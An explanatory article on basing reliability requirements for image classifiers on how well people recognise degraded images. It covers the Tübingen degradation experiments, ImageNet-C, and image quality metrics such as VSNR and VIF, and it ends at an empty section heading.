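# Human perceptual performance as a baseline for reliability requirements on image classifiers

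## Why machine vision lacks requirements and what a human baseline offers

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "not car". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. When a classifier takes over a visual task from people, its developers have to decide how well it must cope with fog, dusk, a shaking camera or ice on the lens. One proposal is to measure how far an image can deteriorate before people start making more mistakes, and to require the classifier to tolerate at least as much deterioration. Software engineers at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo have been turning this proposal into testable requirements since 2020.

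### What nobody can write down

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 of them. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, and a tester can check the program's behaviour against those rules. No programmer has a rule for identifying which grids show a car, so people train classifiers on examples instead.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, work through an attempt to specify what counts as a pedestrian. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian, but this condition misses somebody in a wheelchair. Practically every pedestrian is under 8 feet tall, but that condition also admits other objects, such as dustbins. A computer can't check the first condition anyway, because "leg" and "torso"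 are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

Dictionaries don't help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which again leaves out wheelchair users, and concludes that the dataset has to count as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki don't accept a training set as a substitute for a specification. A training set is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers every input of a certain kind, including those nobody has collected. For safety purposes they seem to be right, since the dangerous case may well be one that nobody photographed. They also want written requirements for the data, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They estimate that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the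 functional safety standard for road vehicles, remain usable, even on the generous assumption that engineers can interpret the trained model.

A requirement specifies what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether the system meets it. A program can do this check only if it can compute every term in the requirement. "The classifier shall recognise cars in bad weather" is too vague for that. A program could check "Accuracy on photographs with added frost, up to strength *s*, shall be no lower than on the same photographs without it", given the photographs, their correct labels, a program that adds frost, and a value for *s*.

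The frost sentence requires only that frost make no difference, without specifying what a car looks like. Salay and Czarnecki call a rule of this form an invariant, written *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*), where *F* is the classifier and *g* is some change to the image *I*. They list snow, lighting, season and clutter as candidates. No such rule can hold without a limit. Enough snow turns the picture white, and it would then be unreasonable to require a classifier to find the car.

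Rules like this are about reliability. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) takes the term from an IEEE glossary of software engineering, which defines it as a system's ability to perform its required functions in a specified environment. The paper narrows this to whether performance stays the same when the scene or the camera changes in ways that commonly happen.

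### Ordinary changes and attacks

Images can change by accident or by design, and the two call for different measurements. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in symbols. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its correct label, and *D* the population of images it will meet. For ordinary changes, draw a change *c* from a collection *C*, weighted roughly by how often each occurs in the world, and average the accuracy:

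$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

For an attack, somebody who wants the classifier to fail adds a pattern *δ* to the image. The pattern has to stay within a small budget *b*, and the attacker picks whichever one does the most damage:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The double bars stand for a measure of the pattern's size, often the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers call such patterns adversarial. Even a pattern that people can't see can change the label, because the attacker has fitted it to one particular network's weaknesses.

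A human baseline describes average performance, because experiments with volunteers measure accuracy over many pictures and many viewers. Nobody tunes the fog in those pictures to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. Hu and colleagues say they target typical cases from real deployment, not corner cases. A classifier that meets a human-derived requirement may therefore still be easy to fool on purpose, so resistance to attacks needs a separate test.

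Even unintended changes to an image can make machine vision unreliable. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six networks from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families, which convert an image into a list of numbers that other programs then build on. It found the networks generally non-robust across nine kinds of everyday change, including JPEG compression, fog and frost. Blur like that from frosted glass cut the accuracy of one classifier built on such a network by 9.4%. Whether that drop is a defect depends on how well people recognize the same blurred images. If their accuracy falls as much, it is hard to fault the classifier, but if it doesn't fall at all, the images still contain information that the classifier fails to use.

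### What the existing tests leave open

Formal verification, one existing approach, tries to prove that no image within a set distance of a given picture will change the classifier's label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest round of the field's yearly competition, gives a fair idea of the scale of this work. A typical problem consists of one network, one image, a distance and a time limit. In the benchmark for vision transformers, a widely used type of network, the images are 32 by 32 pixels and the distance is 1/255. With the usual 256 levels of intensity, each of an image's 3,072 color values may move one step up or down. That allows up to 3<sup>3072</sup> different images, too many to test one by one, so a proof is needed. Even for images and changes this small, the benchmark's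 designers had to shrink the networks to two and three layers, and these label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

No one would notice a change of one step in 255 in pixel values. Frost on a windscreen alters an image much more, and allowing a larger distance from the original image is not enough to verify a classifier against it. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain why for changes that begin in the physical scene, such as a new viewpoint or a shadow. A distance large enough to include the altered image also includes many images that the change could never produce, so the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

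Their method avoids this problem for camera movement, provided the scene is mostly flat, like a road sign or a runway. In their sketch of the space of possible changes, snow and lens flare still lie further out than the changes it covers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends formal checks to brightness and motion blur for a driving network, so the field is no longer quite limited to tiny changes. But the limits in that work are settings of the image-editing operation (brightness up or down by as much as 0.2, a blur kernel of size 1 to 6), and they don't measure whether a driver could still see the road.

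*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that research on small image changes had never systematically defined "small". Researchers assumed that a small change shouldn't alter what a person perceives, so they were already relying on human vision without measuring it.

The other approach is to alter many pictures visibly and count the errors. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 image transformations to the ImageNet validation images. These are computed changes such as added noise, blur, snow or pixelation, which many papers, including theirs, call corruptions. Each has five preset strengths, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Together these versions form ImageNet-C,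 which became the usual test of this kind.

The benchmark scores a classifier relative to AlexNet, an older network. For each of the 15 transformations, it divides the sum of the classifier's error rates over the five strengths by the same sum for AlexNet, then averages the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, a common network of the time, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. The score is useful for ranking networks, but it isn't a requirement, because no point on the scale marks "good enough" and the formula doesn't include human performance.

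The five strengths also don't correspond to what a person can or can't see. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running "from negligible to pulverizing", which suits a stress test better than a pass mark. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses these images, dropped the fifth strength because it often hides the object.

The severity numbering is also inconsistent. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) measured how far each level departs from the original picture and found the steps unevenly spaced, with "severity 3" meaning quite different amounts of damage for different transformations. Two software packages each offer a "Gaussian blur" in five levels, but the levels don't match. Newer benchmarks haven't necessarily fixed this. The levels in *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in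 aerial search-and-rescue images, were chosen to span mild to severe, without being fitted to measurements from real incidents.

ImageNet-C is also dated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that pictures scraped from the web already include plenty of blur and compression, so a good score from a network trained on them may reflect familiarity more than any general ability to cope with distortion. That is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether networks generalise. It matters less for a safety requirement, because a car that handles fog only because its network trained on fog can still meet the requirement.

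### The human baseline and its four choices

None of this gives a reason for setting the limit at one value rather than another. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), people who build perception systems for vehicles said that quantitative targets are difficult to determine, and two said that clients sometimes give them targets nobody can reach.

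The proposal from Toronto and Waterloo is that a change to an image shouldn't affect a classifier's output if it doesn't affect people's judgement of what the image shows. Drivers can cope with some frost on the windscreen, and other road users rely on that, so a machine that replaces a driver should cope with at least as much. The human limit is therefore a minimum, which machines may exceed. Li and colleagues found that the best networks now match or beat the best human observers in their study on six deliberately strange new transformations.

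A human baseline does not solve the problem of defining a car or a pedestrian. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) separates specifying a concept from specifying how well a system must perceive it, and treats human performance as a reference for the latter.

To turn the sentence into a number, somebody has to decide which changes to include, how to measure their size, whose performance to use as the baseline, and what counts as a pass.

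In their 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues sorted possible changes to an image by whether they arise in the light, in the air between object and camera, in the object itself, or in the camera. They included only changes that a program can apply to an existing picture, such as noise, and left others, such as putting different clothes on a pedestrian, for later work. The relevant changes also depend on where the system will be used. For example, heavy snow is a poor test for a car that will only drive in the tropics.

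The size of an image change is hard to measure because the same setting on an editing tool affects different pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same adjustment can obscure detail in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore use an image quality metric to calculate a score called visual change, which runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). Any single score can still miss some effects of a change. *AegisBench* has two kinds of haze that leave almost the same contrast in the picture, yet at the same severity one detector found 39% of the people under one haze and 6% under the other. Human searchers might also struggle with the second haze, but contrast alone can't show whether they would. A human baseline needs a measure that tracks the visual information viewers actually lose.

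The limit also depends on the viewers and how they are tested. Li and colleagues recruited 19 people from a university, screened their eyesight, sat them in a dark room, showed them each picture for 2.5 seconds and paid a bonus for good scores. For their 2022 experiments, Hu and colleagues hired people online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds. People can presumably tolerate more damage to a picture when they see it for longer, so viewing time affects the limit, as does the choice of the average viewer or the best one.

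To pass, a classifier could be required to match human accuracy, to match its own accuracy on the unaltered pictures, or to give each altered picture the label it gave the original, right or wrong. Hu and colleagues wrote requirements of the last two kinds. Under the second rule, a classifier that falls from 99% on clear photographs to 98% on frosted ones fails, while one that scores 70% on both passes.

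## The 2018 Tübingen experiments on recognising degraded images

Basing a reliability limit on human vision requires measuring how well people recognise images as they degrade. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 individual answers in a laboratory at the University of Tübingen. They wanted to find out whether neural networks cope with degraded images as well as people do, not to set a pass mark. Their method is still relevant to pass marks because anyone using it must decide how long people may look, which answers they may give and who takes part.

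### One trial

The observer sits in a dark room, chin on a rest, 123 cm from the monitor. A small square in the middle of the screen marks where to look. After 300 milliseconds, a picture about 6.5 cm wide replaces the square for 200 milliseconds, the same duration as in Hu and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Random noise then covers the same spot for another 200 milliseconds. Finally, 16 icons appear for 1.5 seconds, and the observer clicks the one that fits the picture best, guessing if necessary. If the observer clicks more than once, the last click counts. The next trial then starts automatically. Trials without a click, 1.91% on average, count as errors.

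Psychologists call this a forced-choice task because the viewer must pick one label from a fixed list and can't answer "no idea". This puts viewers and classifiers under the same rule.

The short exposure is meant to limit people's use of processing that the tested networks lack. The networks pass information in one direction, from pixels to label, once per picture. The brain also has many connections running the other way, through which later stages of processing can influence earlier ones, and a longer look would give people time to process the image repeatedly. People can identify objects in ordinary photographs in less than 200 milliseconds, within a single fixation (the moment during which the eyes rest on one point). Many researchers infer that such quick recognition relies mainly on the forward direction.

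The noise patch, or mask, is there to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture, which can continue after the picture disappears. Its coarse patterns are strong and its fine ones weak, in roughly the proportion found in natural photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say only that the mask keeps feedback as low as an experiment of this kind can, and they cite a critic of inferring one-way processing from speed. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, explain that the tight deadline for clicking was meant to ensure that answers reflected perception rather than reasoning.

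The team also had to choose how strong to make the mask. After the first six experiments they strengthened it by multiplying its pixel values by four and clipping any values outside the displayable range. A stronger mask presumably lowers people's accuracy somewhat, so the human figures from the first six experiments and the last six come from slightly different tasks.

### From 1,000 labels to 16

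ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Someone who sees a German shepherd for a fifth of a second will say "dog", and marking that answer wrong would test knowledge of breeds. The team therefore started from the 91 everyday categories of MS COCO, another collection of labelled pictures. They assigned ImageNet's categories to these where possible, using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They kept 16 that were unambiguous and had enough pictures. Five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), and the other six are everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard).

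The networks had learned all 1,000 categories and needed no retraining. For each picture, a network assigns every category a probability. The team added the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get a score for "dog" and scored the other 15 broad categories the same way, ignoring any of the 1,000 that belonged to none of the 16. They took the broad category with the highest score as the network's answer. Random guessing gets 1 in 16 right, or 6.25%.

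Any limit measured this way applies only to these 16 categories. Blur that leaves a car easy to tell from a clock may make it hard to tell from a van, so a developer can't apply the limit to more specific labels.

The choice of pictures also limits the results. The team removed the 5% that were unusually bright or dark, because people's eyes adapt to the screen's average brightness and would have had trouble with these pictures for reasons unrelated to the experiment. This makes sense in a laboratory, but people driving at night see many unusually dark scenes. The pictures also came from ImageNet's training set, which the networks had learned from, so the networks' scores on unaltered pictures overstate how well they would do on new ones. Their failures on altered versions are more striking, however, because they had trained on the originals.

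### How accuracy fell

Twelve experiments each tested a different image transformation. Most had five or six observers, and the one that compared colour with greyscale had three. Each experiment took an observer 41 or 47 minutes, not counting breaks and about ten minutes of practice. No observer saw the same picture twice within an experiment. Most transformations came in eight strengths, shuffled together, and each observer gave 160 answers per strength.

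The results of the uniform noise experiment are typical. Uniform noise adds to every pixel a random amount between −*w* and *w*, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The pictures were first converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% of their normal contrast, to leave room for the noise. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on some of the same experiments, gives the accuracies. People got 80.5% right without noise, 75.1% at *w* = 0.1, 45.6% at 0.35 and 16.8% at 0.6. Between no noise and *w* = 0.1, the network VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%. Noise at that level therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and each network's by more than 45.

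Colour made little difference to anybody. People lost about 2 points when the pictures turned grey, and the networks in the 2018 paper (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) did about as well as people both there and on pictures in which every colour had become its opposite. People had a small lead with three other transformations:

- low contrast;
- power equalisation, which gives every picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail;
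- phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image against one another.

The lead was larger for uniform noise, blur, and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail such as edges. It was also larger for rotation by a quarter or half turn, and for three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles a picture to resemble something seen from the corner of the eye. At one intermediate strength of the eidolon distortion, people got 75.3% right, while the three networks in the 2017 report averaged 38.3%.

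The eidolon result is hard to explain by practice. Familiarity with fog and snow might give people an unfair advantage in recognising images degraded by them, but as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2017, hardly anyone can have had much experience with eidolons.

The networks also stopped spreading their answers over the 16 categories when the signal got weak. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, whereas people kept using all the categories roughly equally.

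The team first saved the low-contrast pictures as JPEG files, a format that discards some detail to save space, and later repeated the experiment with files that keep all the detail. Three people who saw both sets did 2.7 points better on the second, and VGG-16 did 8.8 points better. If a requirement specifies "contrast reduced to 5%" but not the file format, results can therefore differ by several points, and by different amounts for people and the machine.

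### Training on the test

In the second half of the 2018 study, the team tested whether networks would do better if they were trained on transformed images. They trained ResNet-50 networks with 16 outputs from scratch on pictures from the 16 categories. They used only ordinary colour photographs for one network, and pictures altered by a single transformation for each of the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a medium strength of each transformation.

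| Transformation | People | Network trained on colour photographs | Network trained on this transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Blur (filter width 7 pixels) | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| High-pass filter (width 0.7 pixels) | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Phase noise (up to 90°) | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| Uniform noise (*w* = 0.35) | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |

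The specialised networks beat people in every case, mostly by more than 20 points. The altered pictures evidently still contained enough information to identify the object, and an ordinary network design could learn to use it.

But training on one kind of noise didn't carry over to another. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to most people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise got 79.4% right on that noise but 10.2% on uniform noise, not far above guessing. The network trained on uniform noise got 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. The team then trained two more networks, each on every condition in the experiment except one of the two noises. Both did well on the conditions they were trained on but scored between 11% and 14% on the noise left out, compared with more than 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise.

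A person who copes with one kind of noise can reasonably be expected to cope with another that looks similar, although Geirhos and colleagues compared the two noises only informally and never tested observers on salt-and-pepper noise. The same inference fails for these networks. This is a problem for a requirement that lists its transformations, because passing its noise test would show only that a classifier handles one formula for noise. A developer could train on exactly the listed transformations, beat the human limit on each, and deliver a classifier that fails with a slightly different camera sensor.

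Special training is still a legitimate way to comply if the system will only ever meet the listed transformations. But nobody can list every possible distortion, and the authors call the space of distortions unlimited. A tester could reduce the risk by withholding from the developer a few transformations similar to each listed one and using them only in the final test. The tester would also need human data for these transformations, because the limit is based on human performance.

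The 2018 model results are out of date as a description of machine vision. Wichmann and Geirhos report that a 2021 re-test of 52 networks, on 17 sets of unusual or altered pictures, found near-human robustness in networks trained on at least 14 million images. Two beat people on the overall measure, but none came close to people on blurred pictures. Some of the improvement may come from the familiarity that Li and colleagues suspect, so a tester would do better to check whether robustness to one transformation carries over to another than to assume that it does.

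### A glance or a longer look

The human results haven't become outdated in the same way, but the participants saw each image for a fifth of a second. Whether that limit is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and the study of infants. Competence is what a system knows or can in principle do. Performance is what it does when tested, and superficial obstacles can limit it. Babies look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys because they lack the motor control to act on that knowledge. Sometimes removing the obstacle changes nothing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, but one that researchers raised with sign language still didn't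 master grammar, so the difference from humans appears to be one of competence.

Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair". Researchers can put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its pictures through a model of the retina. They can also put machine limits on people, or give each the version of the task that suits it. The Tübingen protocol puts machine limits on people by showing each image briefly and restricting answers to a fixed list. Firestone illustrates how much a fixed list can matter with patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label as, say, a crossword puzzle. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who had to choose from the network's labels picked the same label as the network more often than chance would produce. If they had been free to give any answer, they would presumably have described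 the patterns as stripes.

The 200-millisecond limit suits a study of whether a network processes pictures as the brain does in its first pass. Firestone's argument is about that kind of question, which he separates from the engineering one. For a safety requirement, by contrast, the classifier's performance matters, because hidden competence doesn't protect anyone on a pedestrian crossing. The human baseline should keep only the obstacles that drivers really face. Drivers can look twice, see the object move and grow as they approach, and slow down if they can't make it out, a response that none of the 16 icons offers.

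*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite mistake, which it calls anthropofabulation, of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A baseline that assumed a driver with unlimited time and perfect attention would make this mistake. At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 3 metres in 200 milliseconds and about 35 metres in the 2.5 seconds that Li and colleagues allowed their observers. When a child runs into the road, the time a driver can use is closer to 200 milliseconds. If a stationary truck is ahead on a clear road, the driver may have even longer than 2.5 seconds.

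How far the time limit lowers the human level is harder to pin down than one would like. Wichmann and Geirhos discuss an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues that showed pictures for only 63 to 71 milliseconds. People choosing between two related categories, such as cat and dog, were right about 75% of the time. Half of such answers would be right by luck. A standard correction for guessing, which assumes that people either know the answer or pick at random, is

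$$k=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers, *c* the share that guessing would produce and *k* the share that people really knew. For the very short exposure this gives (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 50%. The Tübingen observers got 88.5% of unaltered colour pictures right, which with 16 choices comes to about 88%. That looks like a large effect of time, but cats and dogs are easy to confuse, and the pictures in the shorter experiment were big enough to reach into the blurry edge of vision. Time can't take all the credit.

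Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2017 that people with unlimited time and enough training would equal the networks on clean photographs, and they cited benchmark results from expert annotators. Their own observers did much worse, for example calling 11.7% of the cats dogs. The experts had both the time and the training, and their pictures were clean, so the comparison doesn't show how much better people would do with fog or noise if they could keep looking.

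Shuffling the conditions, like the time limit, probably made people perform worse. According to the 2017 report, people tend to do better when all the pictures in a block have the same strength of noise than when the strengths come in random order. Driving in fog is more like the constant block, because the driver has usually been in the fog for some minutes.

All this suggests that the laboratory figures understate what an attentive driver can recognise. If so, a limit derived from them is too lenient for a rule that requires the machine to match human accuracy. It might not be too lenient for a rule based on the *drop* in human accuracy, because a longer look could make the drop larger. Suppose that it raised accuracy on clean pictures from 80% to 95% and on noisy ones from 75% to 85%. People would recognise more of the noisy pictures, but the drop would double from 5 points to 10. The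 human-tolerated range, which ends where the drop becomes significant, could then shrink. Extra time probably helps most where the picture is hard, in which case the range would grow, but only an experiment that changes the viewing time and nothing else could settle this.

Until then, human performance at 200 milliseconds is better for rejecting classifiers than for approving them. A classifier that falls below it has a clear deficiency, but one that reaches it has only matched what people recognise at a glance.

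### Which people, and where

Geirhos and colleagues ran the experiments in a laboratory rather than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, because they could not have controlled presentation times, screens, viewing angles or attention online. Participants saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so a browser that displayed it slightly too long would have changed what was being tested. Differences in screen size and viewing distance would also have changed how the image looked to them.

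The drawback was a very small and rather uniform group of observers. All were students, mostly in their twenties, who reported normal or corrected eyesight, and one was an author of the paper who took part in all but the eidolon experiments. Five such people can show that human vision copes with noise far better than VGG-16 did, because the gap is so large. They are a weak basis for a number meant to represent drivers in general, who include 75-year-olds. Crowd workers are more numerous and usually more varied, which is an advantage when setting a requirement.

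It isn't obvious which setting gives the stricter limit. Careless answers and poor screens lower accuracy, so a requirement to match crowd workers would probably be easier to meet than one to match students using a chin rest. But carelessness also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which can hide a drop that better data would reveal. People would then seem to tolerate a wider range of degradation, and a rule based on the drop would be stricter for the machine. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, stress that accurate claims about an algorithm's success need a rigorous comparison with people on the same task. By that standard, a developer would want to show crowd workers and students at least some of the same pictures before relying on either group's results.

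The last choice is whether to base the requirement on the average observer or the best one. In the colour experiment, one person lost 0.5 points when the pictures turned grey, another lost 1.3 and the third lost 3.9. A requirement based on the first person would allow a classifier almost no loss, while one based on the third would allow about eight times as much. A natural argument for using the best observer is that, for safety, a machine should be as good as a person can be.

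With so few observers, the best score is partly luck. If five observers of equal ability would each get 75% right in the long run, their scores on 160 answers each would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and the highest would on average be some 4 points above 75%. A limit set at the top score would therefore require the machine to be about 4 points more accurate than any of the observers really is. The average of the five varies much less, but it hides the people who see worse, and it leaves open whether the machine should match a typical driver or a good one. Testing more observers would reduce the effect of chance, but choosing which driver to match is a decision about acceptable risk that the developer has to make before measuring anything.

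## The 2020 proposal to set limits with an image quality metric

In their 2020 position paper, Hu and colleagues proposed using an image quality metric to decide how much alteration a machine should tolerate. Such a metric is a program that compares an altered picture with its original and predicts how much worse it looks to a person. If a formula like this could replace human observers, nobody would have to choose observers, screens or viewing times. Hu and colleagues ran no experiments with people.

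### Outputs that stay and outputs that move

Each requirement in the 2020 proposal specifies a transformation defined by a formula, a range for its settings, and how each output should behave across that range. An output should either stay the same (invariance) or change along with the image (equivariance).

A classifier has only one output, so the paper uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. If a transformation moves a car 50 pixels to the left, the box should move with it, so the box's position is equivariant. Its size and the label "car" should not change, so they are invariant. The list of objects is also invariant, because the detector should still find the same objects. Adding noise moves nothing in the scene, so every output should stay the same.

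Hu and colleagues also distinguish changes that people can't see from visible changes that leave objects recognisable. An invisible change should never affect the output, and this needs no further argument. Requiring the same for visible changes needs a separate argument for each type of change.

### One noisy street

To find the range for a transformation, a program tries different strengths and checks them against an "oracle", the software testing term for a source of right answers. The oracle in the demonstration was the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), a metric that Chandler and Hemami introduced in *VSNR* (2007). As Moorthy, Wang and Bovik explain in *Visual Perception and Quality Assessment*, it first subtracts the original picture from the altered one. It then splits the difference into bands of coarser and finer detail and compares the contrast in each band with the faintest contrast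 a person could detect there. That threshold depends on the picture because strong patterns hide, or "mask", weak ones, so grain that stands out against a clear sky can be invisible on gravel. If the difference stays below the threshold, VSNR returns infinity, which means the change is invisible.

Hu and colleagues applied this to a single street photograph from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection of driving images. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, and raised its variance step by step. According to VSNR, the noise stayed invisible up to a variance of 0.067, so they required a detector's output to stay the same throughout that range. They tested YOLO v4, a leading detector at the time. At a variance of 0.001, it labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original photograph.

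One picture is enough to show that YOLO v4 broke this requirement, because the requirement allows no exceptions, but it can't show how often such errors happen. The noise is random, so another sample with the same variance might have caused different errors or none. The limit of 0.067 applies only to this picture, because masking differs from picture to picture. Only one of the two changes was a mistake. The other was the detection of a car that was really there, which the invariance rule also counts as a failure. That is defensible, since a detector that needs random noise to find a car has found it by luck.

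The limit looks wrong. The paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values, but it was almost certainly 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, noise with a variance of 0.001 would disappear when the program rounded the values to whole numbers, leaving YOLO's input unchanged. On the 0-to-1 scale, a variance of 0.067 means a standard deviation of about 0.26, or 66 of the 255 steps between black and white. The uniform noise that cut the Tübingen observers' accuracy by about 35 percentage points had a smaller variance, about 0.04. Those pictures had low contrast, which made the noise more harmful, but it is hard to believe that anyone would fail to notice noise with a variance of 0.067.

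The finding about YOLO still holds, because its errors began at noise with a standard deviation of only about 8 steps. A careful viewer might notice that much grain in a patch of sky, but would be unlikely to mistake a sign for a traffic light because of it.

There is no general reason to expect a network to ignore what people can't see. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics...*, showed faint striped patterns to 45 image-processing networks and measured how much their internal representations changed. People see stripes of medium width best and need more contrast for wider or narrower ones. None of the networks matched this human relationship between stripe width and sensitivity. They tended to be less sensitive to faint contrast than people, but their responses varied irregularly with stripe width.

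### How VIF measures lost information

People can recognise objects through visible frost and blur. Setting a limit on such changes requires a metric that measures how much they visibly degrade an image. In 2020, Hu and colleagues left open which metric to use. By 2022 they relied mainly on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which Sheikh and Bovik introduced in *Image Information and Visual Quality*.

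A simpler choice would be the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the pixels of two pictures. Sheikh and Bovik illustrate its weakness with three altered versions of one photograph, all with about the same error. Stretching the contrast made the photograph look better than the original, while blur and JPEG compression made it look clearly worse.

VIF estimates how much of the information in the original still reaches the viewer's brain. The calculation has five steps.

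1. A wavelet transform splits each picture into bands. Each band holds detail of one size and direction, such as fine vertical edges, and each number in it (a coefficient) gives the strength of that detail at one spot.
2. A statistical model describes the coefficients of natural photographs. It treats each one as a bell-curve random value multiplied by a local strength, which is high in foliage and along edges and low in empty sky. The program estimates these strengths from the original.
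3. A model of the damage treats each altered coefficient as the original one multiplied by a gain *g*, plus random noise with variance *σ<sub>v</sub>*². Blur lowers *g* and grain raises *σ<sub>v</sub>*². The program estimates both, window by window, by comparing the two pictures.
4. A model of the eye adds further noise, with a fixed variance *σ<sub>n</sub>*², to both pictures. It stands for everything imprecise about human vision.
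5. The program works out how many bits of information a viewer could extract from each picture, adds them up over the bands, and divides the altered picture's total by the original's.

For a single coefficient whose variance in the original is *σ<sub>c</sub>*², the information in the original and in the altered picture is

$$I_{\text{orig}}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right),\qquad I_{\text{alt}}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

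and for the whole picture

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\sum I_{\text{alt}}}{\sum I_{\text{orig}}},\qquad \Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\text{VIF})$$

The last quantity is visual change. VIF is 1 for an exact copy and 0 if the image retains no information from the original. The table shows the calculation for one coefficient with *σ<sub>c</sub>*² = 15 and *σ<sub>n</sub>*² = 1.

| Change | *g* | *σ<sub>v</sub>*² | Bits | VIF | Δv |
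|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blur that halves this detail | 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Contrast doubled | 2 | 0 | 2.97 | 1.48 | 0 |

Doubling the contrast pushes VIF above 1 because the signal grows while the eye's noise stays the same. The formula sets the visual change to 0 in such cases, since a change that makes the picture clearer shouldn't count as damage.

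*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition. In its examples, a photograph with a trace of frost has a visual change of 0.005, and two with much more frost have 0.71 and 0.96. The 2022 version by Hu and colleagues also sets visual change to 0 whenever VSNR returns infinity, a clause that the 2024 paper leaves out. The clause is useful because VIF falls a little even when the added noise is too faint to see. But if VSNR is as lenient on other pictures as it was on the street photograph, the clause will record some plainly noisy pictures as unchanged.

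Visual change also reflects whether a brightness setting helps or harms a particular photograph. Suppose a program doubles every pixel value, up to a maximum of 255. In a photograph taken at dusk, a car roof at 50 against a road at 30 becomes 100 against 60. The difference doubles, as in the last row of the table, and visual change is 0. In a photograph taken at noon, a roof at 200 and a road at 140 both become 255, and the edge between them disappears. A limit of "up to double the brightness" would allow both pictures, but a limit on visual change would probably exclude the second if enough of it had washed out in this way.

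### Where the measure doesn't apply

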